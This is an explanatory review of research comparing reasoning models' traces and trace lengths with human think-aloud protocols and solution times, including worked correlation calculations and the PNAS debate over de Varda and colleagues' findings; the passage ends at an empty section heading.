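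The researchers tested whether a better order would help models by turning the successful topologies into instructions and adding them to the problems. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, which have unclear goals and no agreed solution. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points across all problem types. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and included five concrete actions for each element, so this advice may have contributed as much to the gain as the order did.

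### Human schemes applied only to models

Other researchers have used coding schemes developed for people to study models alone. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld studied hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, and divided their problem solving into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. He later added monitoring, which covers remarks about how the work is going.

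*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used these episodes, plus an eighth for giving the final answer, to code 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 did the coding and agreed with human coders at a kappa of 0.83 on 7,067 sentences. Reading and analysis came mostly at the start, implementation peaked in the middle, and verification increased towards the end. Reasoning models spent 9% to 14% of their tokens exploring, compared with less than 3% in ordinary models' answers.

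*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) applies a scheme from education that ranks thinking in six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The researchers ran seven reasoning models on 3,138 mathematics problems and had a language model label the steps. Its labels agreed with those of two human coders at kappas of about 0.92 and 0.91. Most models moved from remembering and understanding to applying and then evaluating. Creating made up less than 1% of steps in every model.

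The paper points out that this sequence follows Bloom's order, although nobody trained the models to do so. But any solver has to take in a problem before working on it, and needs a result before checking it. Without a comparison to people solving the same problems, the sequence can't show whether the models resemble people in particular.

The choice of scheme also affects what counts as a match, since two solvers could look alike in Schoenfeld's scheme and different in Bloom's, or the reverse. If a model repeats a question word for word and then paraphrases it, Schoenfeld's scheme counts both steps as reading, while Bloom's counts the first as remembering and the second as understanding. Bloom's scheme counts both recalling a theorem and repeating the question as remembering, whereas Schoenfeld's would count the first as analysis and the second as reading.

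A more detailed scheme can separate behaviours that these two would combine, but its labels are somewhat less reliable. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 277,534 steps into 17 categories drawn from logic, education and psychology. Agreement between the language model and expert coders was 0.81 over all steps but only 0.59 when each category counted equally, because the model did worse on rare categories. These included two kinds of reflection, asking what would have happened otherwise and working out why something went wrong. Agreement was therefore weak for some of the behaviours that matter most in a comparison with people.

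The human coders in these three studies labelled text that models had written. Only the 28-element study recorded people solving the problems.

| Study | Scheme | Agreement with human coders (kappa) | People solving problems aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kargupta and colleagues | 28 cognitive elements | none reported | 236 |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | Schoenfeld's episodes | 0.83 | none |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Bloom's taxonomy | 0.91 to 0.92 | none |
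| Chen and colleagues | 17 mental processes | 0.81 over steps, 0.59 over categories | none |

### Models that imitate students

Researchers can also ask a model to pretend to be a person thinking aloud. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) did this in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, using 630 remarks that ten students made while working through chemistry problems in tutoring software. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. The model saw either the student's previous remark alone or that remark along with the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

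The imitations were much longer than the students' real remarks. When one student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 continued with a full worked solution. The imitations also had little in common with the real remarks in meaning, averaging 0.16 with little context and 0.19 with more on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. They followed the preceding text too closely. Their similarity to it was higher than that of the students' own next remarks, by 0.22 with little context and 0.44 with more.

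GPT-4.1 was overconfident about the students as well. They got about 36% of the steps right, but its average estimate of their chance of success was 69% with little context and 83% with more. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no prediction instead, the error fell to 6 and 20 percentage points, respectively. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, was also too coherent, verbose and confident. Borchers and colleagues attribute this partly to training on polished expert solutions and partly to the models lacking the memory limits that make people hesitate and break off. They used short prompts to see what the models would do by default, so more detailed prompts or training on real think-aloud records might produce better imitations.

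These results show how well a model can portray a novice, not how a reasoning model solves a chemistry problem for itself. Neither GPT-4.1 nor WizardLM-2 is a reasoning model. A model that writes unconvincing student dialogue could still solve problems in a human-like way, and even a perfect imitation would show only that the model had learned how students talk.

### Speech against writing

Even when people and models solve the same problems, a coder has to compare speech with writing. Participants speak as their thoughts come, and an automatic system transcribes them, often with little punctuation. A reasoning model produces text directly and can write thousands of words without getting tired or losing its place. Dividing by the logarithm of length corrects for how much each produced, but not for these other differences.

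Omissions are the most obvious problem, since people leave practised steps unsaid. Li, Kargupta and colleagues accept that this could partly explain why most elements scored higher in models, but argue that it makes the exceptions, context awareness and self-awareness, more notable. This is a good reply as far as omissions go, because they can only lower the human scores. But other differences could raise them. Thinking aloud, for instance, naturally prompts people to remark that they are stuck or bad at a certain kind of problem.

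Think-aloud instructions also discourage people from explaining themselves to a listener, but Olmo-3-7B's trace about the slow-texting friend refers to a user and introduces its plan. A coder can find more to mark in a trace that labels each stage than in a mumbled "okay, so", even if both solvers did the same thing. Using the same rules for both groups makes the comparison fair only if GPT-4.1, which did the coding, recognises an element equally well in rough speech and in tidy prose. To check this, people could rewrite some of the spoken transcripts as clear prose without adding any steps, and GPT-4.1 could code both versions.

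### What the coders respond to

Coders may also label a step by its wording instead of by what it does. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) does this explicitly, starting a new "thought" wherever a trace contains "Wait" or "Alternatively". The rule is easy to apply and repeat, but it would count a "wait" that changes nothing and miss a change of approach that uses neither word.

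Language models that read whole sentences could have a subtler version of the same problem. Li, Fan and colleagues found that exploring sentences often contained words such as "maybe" and "suspect", while monitoring sentences contained "confusing" and "messy". They take this as a sign that the episodes capture real differences in behaviour, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-5 had chosen the labels by looking for those words. Good agreement with human coders doesn't rule this out, because the humans read the same words. Removing or swapping the words and coding the traces again would be a more direct test.

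Some evidence suggests that a model's trace can contain the wording of a check without much actual checking. Chen and colleagues found that when models double-checked an answer they had already reached, the check was usually shallow and rarely led to a substantial revision. In 62 cases where a model had failed to correct itself, the researchers explicitly prompted it to reflect more deeply, and 43 of the new answers were correct. A coding scheme with a single category for verification would have counted the shallow checks the same as thorough ones.

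Distillation makes this worse because it copies phrasing as well as method. A model can evidently reproduce the pattern of good problem solving without much of the skill. Li, Fan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, divided its tokens among the episodes much as its teacher did. Yet it correctly answered only 36% of the text problems in the 28-element study, compared with 84% for DeepSeek-R1.

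A scheme built from human research also has no categories for steps people never take. Researchers sometimes add categories for parts of a trace that don't fit. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy* adds an episode for the final answer, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds a category for Markdown formatting, such as dashes used as a dividing line. These additions cover harmless leftover text, but a strange way of reasoning is more likely to end up in an ordinary category. If a model solved 42 − 86 by counting down one number at a time for eighty-six steps, a coder would reasonably mark sequential organisation and forward chaining, two of the most common elements in both people and models.

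The finding that models show nearly every human element is therefore partly a product of the list. The 28 elements could have revealed that models don't do something people do, but not the reverse. Chen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by calling their human categories "descriptive templates" and making no claim about the mechanisms inside a model. This is a fair defence of the scheme as a way to describe traces, but it also means that matching categories alone can't show that people and models share a process.

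Coding the content of each step would make the comparison stricter. The search graphs that Wurgaft and colleagues drew for the Game of 24 already record this content. People tried addition and multiplication about equally often, but they set far more goals that led to 24 by multiplying, such as 8 and 3, than by adding, such as 20 and 4. A coder using the 28 elements would mark both kinds of goal as backward chaining and miss the difference. The researchers had no models play the game, but graphing reasoning models' attempts at the same 200 problems in the same way would show whether they share this preference.

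## Correlating the length of reasoning with human solution time

To measure length-time alignment, a researcher needs only a set of problems, the time people spent on each one, and the number of tokens a model wrote before answering. This avoids the step-by-step judgements needed to code a trace, which may depend on wording, and it works even for closed models with hidden traces. But the count ignores the trace's content, so 300 tokens of careful derivation count as the same effort as 300 tokens of repetition.

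### How to calculate it

For each problem in a task, the researcher finds the mean human time and the model's trace length, then takes the logarithm of both. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the reason: both quantities include a few very large values, and ratios suit them better than differences. On a log scale, going from 5 seconds to 10 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. Within-task alignment is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of logs:

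r(x, y) = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x is a problem's log trace length minus the task average, y is the same for log human time, and the sums run over all problems.

To compute cross-task alignment, the researcher averages trace length and human solution time over the problems in each task, then applies the same formula to those averages, with one pair per task. Cross-task and within-task alignment can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes about 100 tokens for every sum, about 1,000 for every logic problem and about 5,000 for every grid puzzle, with small random variations. If people also find sums quickest and grid puzzles slowest, the model's cross-task alignment will be high, but its within-task alignment will be near zero because it writes no more for a hard sum than for an easy one.

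Problem length alone could produce a correlation, as the number of digits could in the earlier subtraction example. A partial correlation removes the part that length explains. If z is the log of problem length, again minus its average, the formula is:

partial r = (r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(x, z)²) × (1 − r(y, z)²))

Another way to get the same number is to predict trace length and human time from problem length, each with a straight line on the log scale, and then correlate the errors of the two predictions. The table shows this for five invented problems. Its last two columns give each actual value divided by the value predicted from problem length.

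| Invented problem | Words | Mean human time | Trace length | Trace, actual / predicted | Time, actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 s | 64 tokens | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| B | 8 | 16 s | 128 tokens | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| C | 16 | 8 s | 512 tokens | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| D | 32 | 32 s | 256 tokens | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| E | 32 | 64 s | 1,024 tokens | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect a correlation, and this example uses base 2 because it gives whole numbers. The log trace lengths are 6, 7, 9, 8 and 10, and the log times are 2, 4, 3, 5 and 6. Subtracting the averages, 8 and 4, gives −2, −1, 1, 0 and 2 for the traces and −2, 0, −1, 1 and 2 for the times. The products of the paired differences add up to 7, and each set of squares adds up to 10, so the correlation is 7 / √(10 × 10), or 0.70.

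Log problem length correlates at 0.79 with both the traces and the times. Controlling for it reduces the correlation between traces and times from 0.70 to (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20. Problem C accounts for most of this drop, because the model wrote twice as much as expected for a problem of that length, while people took half as long as expected.

This correction can also remove too much. A sum with three numbers is longer than a sum with two, but it also takes more calculation, and the formula can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of calculating. A partial correlation may therefore underestimate how closely the model's effort matches people's. It also doesn't correct for unmeasured influences, such as unfamiliar words that slow people down and prompt a model to write more.

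### Seven tasks and DeepSeek-R1

Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT made this measure well known with *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025. An earlier preprint covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version covers seven tasks. The main model was DeepSeek-R1. Wang (2026) explains in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that at least three of the human datasets came from earlier studies.

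| Task | What solvers do | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | calculate with numbers in digits | 84 | 60, for both arithmetic tasks |
| Verbal arithmetic | calculate with numbers in words | 84 | see above |
| Syllogisms | solve problems in deductive logic | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | combine given relations to infer a new one | 84 (86 in Wang's count) | 310 |
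| Intuitive reasoning | judge causes in short everyday stories | 144 | 58 |
| ARC | work out how coloured grids change, and apply the rule to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on the problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang give the average within-task correlation as 0.57 and the cross-task correlation as 0.97. Davidson (2025) reports in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* that the correlations for individual tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. *The cost of thinking*, from MIT News, reports that arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and ARC the most demanding.

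Controlling for problem length lowered the within-task correlation from 0.57 to 0.43, reducing the shared variance from about 32% to about 18%. Problem length therefore accounts for a good part of the original correlation, but a moderate correlation remains.

How impressive that is depends partly on how reliable the human data are. De Varda and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting participants into halves, as in the forty-person example earlier. Reliability probably differs a great deal between tasks. Wang's counts work out at about ten attempts per problem for arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and ARC, but about 233 for relational reasoning. If a single person's time had a reliability of 0.1 on every task, the average of ten people's times would have a reliability of 0.53, and the best possible correlation with it would be 0.73. For 233 people, the reliability would be 0.96 and the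 best possible correlation 0.98. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be fairly good with ten people but mediocre with 233.

The result also held when De Varda and colleagues repeated the analysis with five more open models: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later retested DeepSeek-R1 on six of the tasks, leaving out ARC, and found an average within-task correlation of 0.64. On the same six tasks, Hu and Wang found correlations from 0.24 to 0.87 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.27 to 0.91 for gpt-oss-120b.

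ARC, the task that demands the most of both people and models, gives weaker results, at least in one reanalysis. Wang correlated the ranks of trace lengths and human times over the 400 ARC problems and got only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The lowest value in Davidson's account of the original study is 0.34. The gap may arise because Wang correlated ranks while the original study correlated logs, but the match is loose either way.

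All these repetitions use the same human times, so they show that the result holds for many models but don't test whether it would hold for other people or problems. If something peculiar to the 84 relational problems made both people and DeepSeek-R1 slow, every later model could show the same correlation for the same reason.

### How much seven averages can show

The correlation of 0.97 attracted the most attention, but it is based on only seven points. The standard way to find its margin of error is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), whose sampling distribution is closer to normal. The standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of points. For r = 0.97 and n = 7, z is 2.09 and its standard error is 0.5. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.11 to 3.07, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.80 and 0.996. Trace length could therefore explain between 65%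 and 99% of the variance between tasks.

Even the bottom of that range is a strong correlation, so the match between tasks is unlikely to be due to noise. But the calculation treats the seven tasks as a random sample of all reasoning tasks, when in fact De Varda and colleagues chose them. Their set ranged from simple sums to ARC, which made a high correlation easier to get than it would have been with seven similar logic tests.

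Other differences between the tasks could contribute. A story takes longer to read than a sum. People answer ARC problems by editing a grid, so their times include editing as well as thinking. It is hard to control for such differences with only seven data points, because each control variable uses up a degree of freedom.

In Hu and Wang's results, the cross-task correlation was about 0.89 for the two gpt-oss models on six tasks, without ARC. This estimate is only a little lower but much less certain, since the 95% interval for 0.89 with six points runs from 0.28 to 0.99. Both the models and the set of tasks changed, so we can't tell from these figures whether ARC was responsible for the drop.

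Within-task correlations are usually calculated from more data points, but the number can still be small. With the 20 problems of the formal logic task, a correlation of 0.57 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.81. With the 144 intuitive problems, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.67.

### Choosing the better explanation

Arthur collected new human times on a different kind of reasoning called abduction, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each problem gave two observations, from the start and end of a short story, and two guesses about what happened in between. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and afterwards the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. Solvers had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance (the correct answer).

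Arthur chose abduction to rule out a shortcut. Some forms of syllogism are harder than others, so a model could learn to recognise a hard form and write more whenever it appears, without searching more. Abductive problems have no such forms, which makes the shortcut less likely, though a model might still get some idea of the difficulty from the content, for instance when a story is unusual.

Arthur recruited 127 people and excluded seven who answered implausibly fast or took far too long. The remaining 120 each worked on 40 of the 160 problems, so about 30 people attempted each problem. Arthur set no time limit but asked them to be as quick as they could while staying accurate, and gave the models almost the same instructions. The two guesses in each problem differed by at most one word, but the problems ranged from 19 to 70 words. Problem length correlated with human time at 0.67, so Arthur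 reported partial correlations controlling for length throughout.

| Reasoning model | Partial r, single run | Partial r, average of several runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 0.55 (25 runs) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.37 (10 runs) |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 | not tested |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 (25 runs) |

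The correlations hardly changed when Arthur left out wrong answers or used ranks instead of logs. Averaging trace lengths over the models gave a correlation of 0.42. Arthur compares this with de Varda and colleagues' results of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning. Noise in the human times is unlikely to explain the low relational figure, because those human averages draw on about 233 attempts per problem.

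Larger models did not match people better. The trace lengths of GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), fit human times better than those of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, or Kimi-K2, which has a trillion.

The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, explained 30.3% of the variance in human times that remained after the correction for length. The human times had a reliability of 0.861, and 0.303 / 0.861 gives the 35% of explainable variance that Arthur reports. This may be a slight underestimate, because if 0.861 describes the times before the correction, removing length also removed entirely reliable variance. Length explains 0.67², or about 45%, of the total variance, so the reliability of the remainder would be (0.861 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.75, and the model's share would rise to about 40%. On either figure, the length of the model's trace does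 not account for most of what makes one abductive problem slower than another for people.

Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the models. Arthur's single runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most probable next token. Arthur then had three models solve the same problems many times at their developers' recommended temperatures, which allow some randomness, and averaged the trace lengths for each problem. All three correlations rose. The gains for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B were significant, but the small gain for DeepSeek-R1 could be chance. The estimates settled after 8 runs for DeepSeek-R1, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 19 for GPT-OSS-20B.

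Averaging over runs helps for the same reason as averaging over people, because random variation in either quantity pulls the correlation towards zero. A single run is a noisy estimate of how much a model usually writes about a problem. At temperature 0, models also sometimes get stuck in loops and produce very long traces, although removing the worst cases made little difference. A higher temperature doesn't always help, since GPT-OSS-20B's correlation fell to 0.22 at temperature 2 and had not settled after 25 runs.

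Single runs are a poor basis for ranking models. Averaged over 25 runs, GPT-OSS-20B reached the same correlation that the larger GPT-OSS model reached in one run, and nobody knows how much averaging would improve the larger model's result. De Varda and colleagues' within-task correlations may be too low for the same reason, as Arthur suggests.

### Decisions without a right answer

The arithmetic, logic and abduction tasks all have correct answers. Davidson used content moderation to test whether the match between reasoning length and human solution time extends to judgements that don't. 1,854 people in the United States each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied in the slur they contained, if any, and in details such as their topic, the user's apparent race and gender, and the number of likes.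 Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, then judged the same pairs.

This design sets the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from how long people took. The choice is easy when only one post contains a racist slur, and harder when both contain the same slur, because solvers have to weigh the other details. People took about 31% longer over pairs with the same slur than over other pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. The posts shared a format and varied little in length, so longer reading can't explain much of the difference.

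The size of the correlation depended almost entirely on how Davidson grouped the decisions.

| Grouping of decisions | Number of points | Correlation across the six models | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,071 | 0.15 to 0.19 | not estimated |
| By slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| By slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| By slurs alone | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

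Only one person judged each pair, so each individual human time is affected by that person's distractions and reading speed. Davidson adjusted for differences between participants and for practice, but most of the noise remained. Even a predictor that captured the main effect of every detail in the posts would have correlated with individual times at only about 0.26. Grouping similar decisions averages out the noise but keeps the differences in difficulty. When Davidson randomly assigned decisions to groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, so averaging alone doesn't produce the match between reasoning length and human time.

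The correlation of 0.93 describes 28 kinds of decision, while the 0.17 from the same experiment describes individual decisions, so the higher figure is not stronger evidence of shared effort. Trace length seems to reflect which kinds of choice people find hard, but it predicts little about how long a particular person will spend on a particular pair. The same applies to de Varda and colleagues' cross-task figure, which averages over far more varied problems.

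A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not by how much. A model could write ten times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one, while a person takes only a quarter longer, and its trace lengths could still correlate almost perfectly with human times. Across Davidson's six models, human time was only 6% to 21% longer when the trace was twice as long.

### Sentences that people find hard to parse

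A model can spend more effort on problems that people find harder, yet the amount of effort can still be strange. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on two kinds of sentence that psychologists use because people misread them. A garden-path sentence leads readers into a wrong interpretation that they have to undo. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb. A comparative illusion sounds fine at first but makes no sense, as in "More people have been to Russia than I have."

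DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for these sentences than for ordinary control sentences, which resembles the human pattern. But it also wrote far too much about the controls, repeating itself over sentences that people understand without effort. Marjanović and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the process is human-like, despite the match in relative length. Similarly, DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, but still sometimes reasons too long about simple questions.

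A correlation between reasoning length and human solution time would largely miss unnecessary reasoning. If a model added 500 needless tokens to every trace, its longest traces would still go with the hardest sentences. Comparing the model directly with people on the controls is a better way to find this excess, because people's effort there is close to the minimum.

### Effort, accuracy and task time

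Length-time alignment is easy to confuse with comparing errors, which measures whether people and models fail on the same problems. In Arthur's study, they often did. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the problems DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Across all 160 problems, the share of models that answered correctly correlated with human accuracy at 0.67 after the correction for length.

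That is higher than any of Arthur's correlations between trace length and time, but it measures something different, since a model that wrote exactly 200 tokens about every problem could still make human-like errors. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Arthur raised Qwen3-32B's temperature from 0 to 2, the model's length-time correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.29, while its match with human accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.54. Solving more problems doesn't bring a model's effort closer to people's either. GPT-OSS-120B had the best length-time alignment but the lowest accuracy of the reasoning models, at 82.5%, compared with 89.4% for DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate.

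Comparing trace length with human solution time has an advantage over comparing errors, because it can still work when a model makes no mistakes. In a test by Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved every numeric arithmetic, syllogism and formal logic problem, whereas people got between 84% and 96% right. The model made no errors to compare with human errors, but its traces still varied in length.

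*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces to predict human accuracy on everyday reasoning problems. People were less accurate on problems with longer traces (p = 0.001), even after controls for the type of problem and for how strongly another model, Gemma 3 27B, favoured the correct answer. This suggests that trace length gives some indication of how difficult people find a problem. It doesn't establish that people took longer on those problems, because a tempting wrong answer can make people both fast and inaccurate.

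Other research uses human solution time to predict whether a model will succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This result does not depend on how much the model writes. A model might reliably complete tasks that take an expert ten minutes, fail at those that take a week, and write equally long traces for both.

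## The dispute over whether trace length measures effort

A correlation between trace length and human time doesn't by itself show that a model reasons as people do. That conclusion needs four claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Trace length rises and falls with human solution time.
2. Trace length reflects how much computation a model needs to solve a problem.
3. Models and people therefore find the same problems costly.
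4. Their reasoning processes are therefore alike.

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, so a longer trace always uses more computation. But the second claim is about how much computation is needed. If a model had computed −44 as soon as it read 42 − 86 and then wrote 500 tokens of filler, it would have used the computation for those tokens without needing it.

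De Varda and colleagues make the first three claims. In the preprint abstract of *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, they conclude that reasoning models "mirror core features of problem and task complexity in human cognition". In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) quote a similar conclusion from the published version, that models align with people "in the processing cost associated with solving" problems.

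De Varda and colleagues are more cautious about claiming that the processes are alike. According to MIT News, they concluded that models' approach to thinking is human-like in at least one important way, but not that models recreate human intelligence. They still wanted to know whether models represent information as the brain does. De Varda also noted that traces often contain mistakes or nonsense even when the answer is right, and inferred that the real computation probably doesn't take place in words.

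In 2026, PNAS published three letters disputing the argument, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. Hu and Wang summarise the whole exchange, but Yueqing Hu wrote one of the letters. A different Wang, who took no part in the dispute, describes the letters in much the same way.

### A bird and a car

Dujmović's letter addresses whether similar patterns of effort imply a similar process. As Hu and Wang report it, Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, whose behavior can correlate even though they work by different mechanisms. To extend the analogy, a bird's flight times and a car's driving times over a hundred journeys would correlate almost perfectly, because both depend on distance. Adding more journeys would make the correlation more certain but would not show how the bird or the car moves.

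A problem with more quantities to track will take more work for many kinds of solver, so a correlation between two solvers' effort may mainly reflect differences between the problems.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the alignment is "an empirical phenomenon worth explaining", in the words of their title. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues place the alignment at the rational level, not the algorithmic one. A rational-level account describes how much effort a solver with limited resources should spend on each problem, without specifying the steps it takes. Arthur takes the same position, crediting de Varda for the framing, and suggests that people and models may face similar constraints.

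This reply is largely a concession to Dujmović's point, since it no longer includes any claim about the algorithm. The remaining claim still rules out some systems, such as a chip that subtracts in one operation. The chip uses the same amount of computation for every subtraction, so that amount could not track the time people take.

Hu and Wang also accept the analogy, but they argue that a coincidence between two unrelated processes would not survive a change in the model's effort setting, whereas the alignment in their experiment did. However, the analogy is strong because the bird's and the car's times have a common cause rather than matching by coincidence, so they would still correlate if the driver went faster on every journey.

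### Removing the reasoning

Vankov and colleagues challenged the claim that trace length reflects the computation a model needs. They argued that if it does, making a model write more or less should change its accuracy. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the original tasks under five conditions, including no reasoning trace and the model's own low, medium and high effort settings. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks.

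The researchers also looked at 12 of the original sums. People took longer to add two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, while the model wrote about the same amount for both. Their explanation is that developers train reasoning models on data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, so the models may just be reproducing that pattern.

The letter gives two precedents for distrusting correlations that nobody has tested by manipulating a variable. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but it repeated 256 digits perfectly in a digit span test, where people manage only a handful. Brain-Score ranks vision models by how closely they resemble the brain's object recognition system, but when researchers altered the images, they found that its predictions depended largely on the backgrounds.

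In their reply, de Varda and colleagues defended the link between traces and accuracy, and compared easier and harder sums along several dimensions. Hu and Wang, citing this reply, attribute the long traces for sums like 2 + 2 to a floor, the minimum a model writes however easy the problem is. A floor could also make real differences look small. If a model writes 200 tokens of routine text for any sum, plus 10 tokens of working for one-digit numbers and 40 for two-digit numbers, the working quadruples but the total rises only 14%, from 210 to 240.

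Unchanged accuracy is also weaker evidence against trace length as a measure of effort when a model already gets nearly everything right. An extra minute wouldn't much improve a person's accuracy on 42 − 86. Wang left arithmetic out of an analysis of errors because all the reasoning models were at ceiling.

The objection from the no-trace condition is harder to answer. If gpt-oss-120b does about as well without a trace, it didn't need one to solve those problems. Trace length might still reflect the model's estimate of a problem's difficulty, but that is different from the effort of solving it. To answer the objection, De Varda and colleagues need tasks that the model fails without its trace, and the letter includes at most one.

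The training-data explanation is less convincing. De Varda told MIT News that during reinforcement learning, models explore solutions on their own and training reinforces whatever leads to correct answers, so that phase supplies no demonstrations of the right length. Hu and colleagues also found that distilled models match human times less well than their teachers do, whereas they should match especially well if copying demonstrations were enough.

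Ordinary training on text may still account for part of the correlation between trace length and the time people take. Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt. Its output length correlated with human times at 0.20 after correction for problem length, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.217). On the ARC grid puzzles, however, Wang found a correlation of −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and positive correlations for all five reasoning models in the comparison.

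Another kind of test, which needs no human data, compares a problem with a larger one that contains it. The larger problem should take at least as much work. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add and then square. It was also less accurate on the combined task. In this case, trace length didn't reflect the computation required, though it might on average.

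### An effort setting that changed very little

Hu and Wang tested whether alignment depends on how much effort a model is set to make. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on the six original tasks other than ARC, which they left out because it may depend on visual and spatial knowledge. They considered three possible results:

- Alignment rises with effort, because more computation reflects the difficulty of each problem more closely.
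- Alignment peaks at medium effort, because models think too little at the low setting and too much at the high one.
- Alignment stays the same, because training has already fixed how a model divides its effort among problems.

Alignment stayed almost the same across effort levels. On the transformed scale used for the comparison, average within-task alignment was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. The cross-task correlations were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892.

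Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to judge whether this was evidence of no effect or just a failure to find one. The factors for the three pairs of settings were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were a little over twice as likely if effort made no difference as if it did. By convention, only a factor below 1/3 counts as even moderate evidence of no difference. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models of the same family and one set of human times. They call these results inconclusive and put more weight on the nearly identical averages.

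Those averages are weak evidence too, because the setting hardly changed what the models wrote. On both arithmetic tasks, traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort. The setting changed length more on formal logic and relational reasoning, but these changes were still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang explain in their methods section that unchanged alignment is uninformative if the setting fails to change trace length. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model that barely responds to the setting will write nearly the same traces three times and get nearly the same correlation.

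Even a setting that worked might have left the alignment unchanged. If high effort doubled the length of every trace, it would add the same amount to each length on a log scale. The correlation uses only differences from the average, so it would stay the same. Alignment can change only if a setting lengthens some traces by a larger factor than others. A constant correlation is therefore compatible with a model that reasons twice as much about every problem, one that pads every trace to twice the length, and one whose traces are unaffected by the setting.

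Hu and Wang interpret the result differently. They suggest that the setting caps how much a model may write, while training has already fixed how the model divides its reasoning among problems. They compare this to a practised human skill, which changes little under time pressure. They may be right, but testing this would require limits low enough to cut traces short. They recommend more extreme limits and other model families for future work.

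The small effect of the effort setting also weakens part of the case made by Vankov and colleagues, who used one of the same models. If moving from low to high effort barely changes the traces for arithmetic, nobody should expect it to change accuracy. Their result from the condition without any trace doesn't have this problem, which makes it the most important one in the letter.

### Harder and easier sums

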